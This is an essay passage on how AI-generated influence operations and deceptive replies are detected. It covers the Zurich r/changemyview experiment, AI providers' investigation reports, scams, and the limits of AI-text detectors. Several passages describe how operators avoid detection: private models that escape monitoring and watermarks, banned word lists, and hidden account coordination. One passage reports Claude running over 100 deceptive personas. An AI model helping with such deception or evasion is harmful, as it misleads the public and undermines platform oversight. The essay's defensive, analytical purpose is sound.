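The clearest evidence that readers can overlook machine-written replies comes from an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Over about four months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-generated comments without telling users or moderators. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a model first guessed the original poster's age, gender and politics from their Reddit history.

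The researchers themselves told the moderators about the experiment, and the moderators told the forum in April 2025. The researchers reported in a draft paper that users had never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, and that the comments had been three to six times as likely as human ones to change someone's mind. After protests and an ethics complaint, they decided not to publish.

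The readers' silence doesn't prove that nobody was suspicious, because the forum bans accusations of bad faith and some readers may have kept their doubts to themselves. But the experiment shows that generated replies can win arguments in a forum of attentive readers without those readers publicly raising suspicions.

Reddit itself did better than its users. Its chief legal officer said the company had detected many of the fake accounts, although it hadn't known about the experiment. Platforms can see signals that readers can't, such as how an account logs in and which other accounts it resembles.

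### Private conversations

Private chats leave the least public evidence, because outsiders can't search them. Anthropic found an operation that had cloned a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. His contacts could have phoned him to check whether he was the one writing.

Most of the detailed evidence about private chats comes from scams. In a 2025 case, fraudsters probably based in Cambodia used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from people they had offered easy online work. OpenAI had an unusually good view of this scam because it could read both sides of the conversations. By chance, the fraudsters also texted an OpenAI investigator. A scammer who needed no translation, or used a private model, would have revealed much less.

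Recipients are often in the best position to expose a deceptive chat. In one case, scammers offered more than $5 for a single "like" on TikTok, when sellers of fake likes charged less than $10 for 1,000. That offer was suspicious whether a person or a model had written it.

### What AI providers can see

An AI provider can detect an operation without judging whether text looks machine-written, because it knows what its model wrote. Its investigators can look for accounts that behave alike, then search the web for the text those accounts generated. In one such search, OpenAI found that a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, had produced seven tweets from a single prompt, and that six different X accounts had posted six of them. The search connected these short tweets more firmly than any detector could have from their style.

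Prompts can reveal more than the published text. Operators have asked ChatGPT to edit their performance reviews, sales pitches and progress reports. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), a Russian operation that ran a front "think tank" in Latin America used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI didn't see the operation generate any campaign content. OpenAI placed it in Category 5, the highest rating it had given any operation it disrupted, so one of the most successful operations on record may have published little AI-written text.

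Providers can't recognise every harmful request. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or part of an operation. It therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single requests.

Providers also can't see what people do with other companies' models or with models on their own computers. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister, but the model refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's reports also mentioned locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI learned about this activity only because the user came back for help with the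 reports.

The providers' reports are a biased sample. They cover operators who used the companies' own models and got caught, and the companies choose which cases to publish. OpenAI also has an interest in some of the debates it describes. One operation in its June 2026 report criticised the electricity use of data centres, which OpenAI needs for its business.

### Will operations move to replies?

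Replies are among the hardest texts to judge one at a time, but influence operations won't necessarily move to them. The documented cases suggest that operators choose formats at least as much to reach people as to avoid text detection.

Operations that relied mainly on comments and short posts have usually reached few real people. The Iran-linked tweets typically had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. None of the Philippine comments that OpenAI found had ten or more replies, likes or shares. The Chinese user's own records listed more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments.

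The Rybar tweets suggest why. The most-viewed of the six had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-viewed was written from the same prompt but had only 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. An operator without a large account would need roughly 430 to 1,000 tweets with 150 to 350 views each to match the most-viewed tweet.

Posting at that volume gives detectors more text to analyze. Instructions in the Argentine operation called for each fake account to post 20 times a day. At that rate, an account would produce in one day as many messages as the Fox8-23 classifier needed to reach an AUC of 0.97. That result might not carry over to Argentine Spanish or to better-run accounts.

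The low reach that providers report doesn't prove that replies are ineffective. Anthropic points out that it sees operations while they are still producing content and may stop them before they find an audience. Views are also a poor measure when the aim is to intimidate someone or create a false impression of agreement. The 199 comments under the video about the Pakistani activist could have hurt her even if few other people read them. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, regards the effect of AI-assisted foreign campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

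There are also good reasons to expect more replies. A reply reaches the audience of the post above it, so a new account doesn't need its own followers. Candid.Technology describes an earlier operation that used Claude to run more than 100 personas, which engaged with thousands of real accounts. Claude also decided when the personas should comment, like or share. A private model makes such work cheap and avoids both the provider's monitoring and the watermark. Most readers of a comment thread also aren't looking for AI-written text.

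Private models offer those two advantages in every format. Replies are also harder to detect from their text, because a single reply is often too short for an ordinary detector, while a long article still contains enough text. For an operator with a private model, the main risk is therefore text detection when publishing articles and account detection when posting replies.

Operators' documents show that they worry about being exposed by both their prose and their accounts. Some asked for text without long dashes or in a colloquial tone, and Anthropic found lists of banned words. But a strategy document that one Chinese team uploaded to ChatGPT dealt mainly with keeping Facebook accounts active and hiding their coordination from the platform. The team seems to have thought its accounts were more likely than its prose to expose it.

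The cases don't show a shift from articles to replies. OpenAI was already describing several comment campaigns in June 2025, while its two cases from October 2026 centred on fake journalists and a fake think tank. The Iranian operation planted articles and also generated comments that portrayed the United States as aggressive and Iran as a victim, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026). There are too few cases to measure a trend, and they would omit successful reply campaigns run on private models.

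Influence operations will most likely use more replies without giving up articles, because the two serve different purposes. An article in a real newspaper provides credibility and something to link to, and replies can make it look popular. Replies would become much safer for operators if platforms stopped looking for coordinated accounts.

### Honest people also write with AI

The fact that a machine wrote a text doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive. People use chatbots to translate their opinions, correct their grammar or make a complaint more polite. Text written without AI can also be deceptive, like the copied articles on the Burke Institute's website.

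Whether a text is machine-written is therefore a separate question from whether it is inauthentic, meaning that the people behind it are hiding who they are or pretending to be more numerous than they are. An immigrant and someone posing as one could post the same ChatGPT paragraph about tariffs, and even a perfect detector of AI text would give both posts the same result.

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 50,000 belong to honest people who write with AI and 1,000 belong to an influence operation that does the same. A perfect detector of AI-written text would flag 51,000 accounts, but only about 2% of them would belong to the operation. If the platform suspended every flagged account, it would remove 50 honest users for each of the operation's accounts.

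Now suppose the platform also looks for a behavioural sign, such as a group of new accounts that always reply to the same posts. The sign appears in half of the operation's accounts and in one in 1,000 honest accounts, whether or not their owners use AI. If the platform uses this sign alone, it flags 500 fake accounts and 999 honest ones, so 33% of the flags are right. If it requires both the sign and machine-written text, it flags 500 fake accounts and 50 honest ones, and 91% are right. Text detection alone is a poor basis for a verdict here, but it greatly strengthens the behavioural evidence.

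Requiring a second kind of evidence also protects people whose writing a detector repeatedly misjudges, as long as that evidence isn't derived from the same text score.

A post's topic is no substitute for such evidence. The Chinese operation that complained about data centres shared links to genuine news reports and repeated worries that many Americans hold. A platform that removed machine-written posts on that subject would also have removed posts by some of those Americans.

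Some communities have good reasons to restrict AI text even when it is honest. The rules of r/changemyview required people to disclose it, because members go there to argue with other people. A moderator enforcing such a rule needs to know whether a machine wrote a comment. But breaking the rule doesn't prove that someone belongs to an influence operation, and a warning or a request for disclosure may be enough.

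A platform looking for covert campaigns can treat a high score from an AI-text detector as a reason to examine an account, and information from other organisations can help it investigate. Leads from Meta started two of OpenAI's investigations, and Anthropic found a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group.

Acting on text detection alone would also give operations a new way to attack critics. According to the Chinese user's reports, operators provoked a dissident into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI couldn't confirm the complaints, but X had restricted his account. If a high AI score were enough for a suspension, operators could report any critic who used a chatbot to translate or polish posts, and the accusation of machine writing would be accurate.
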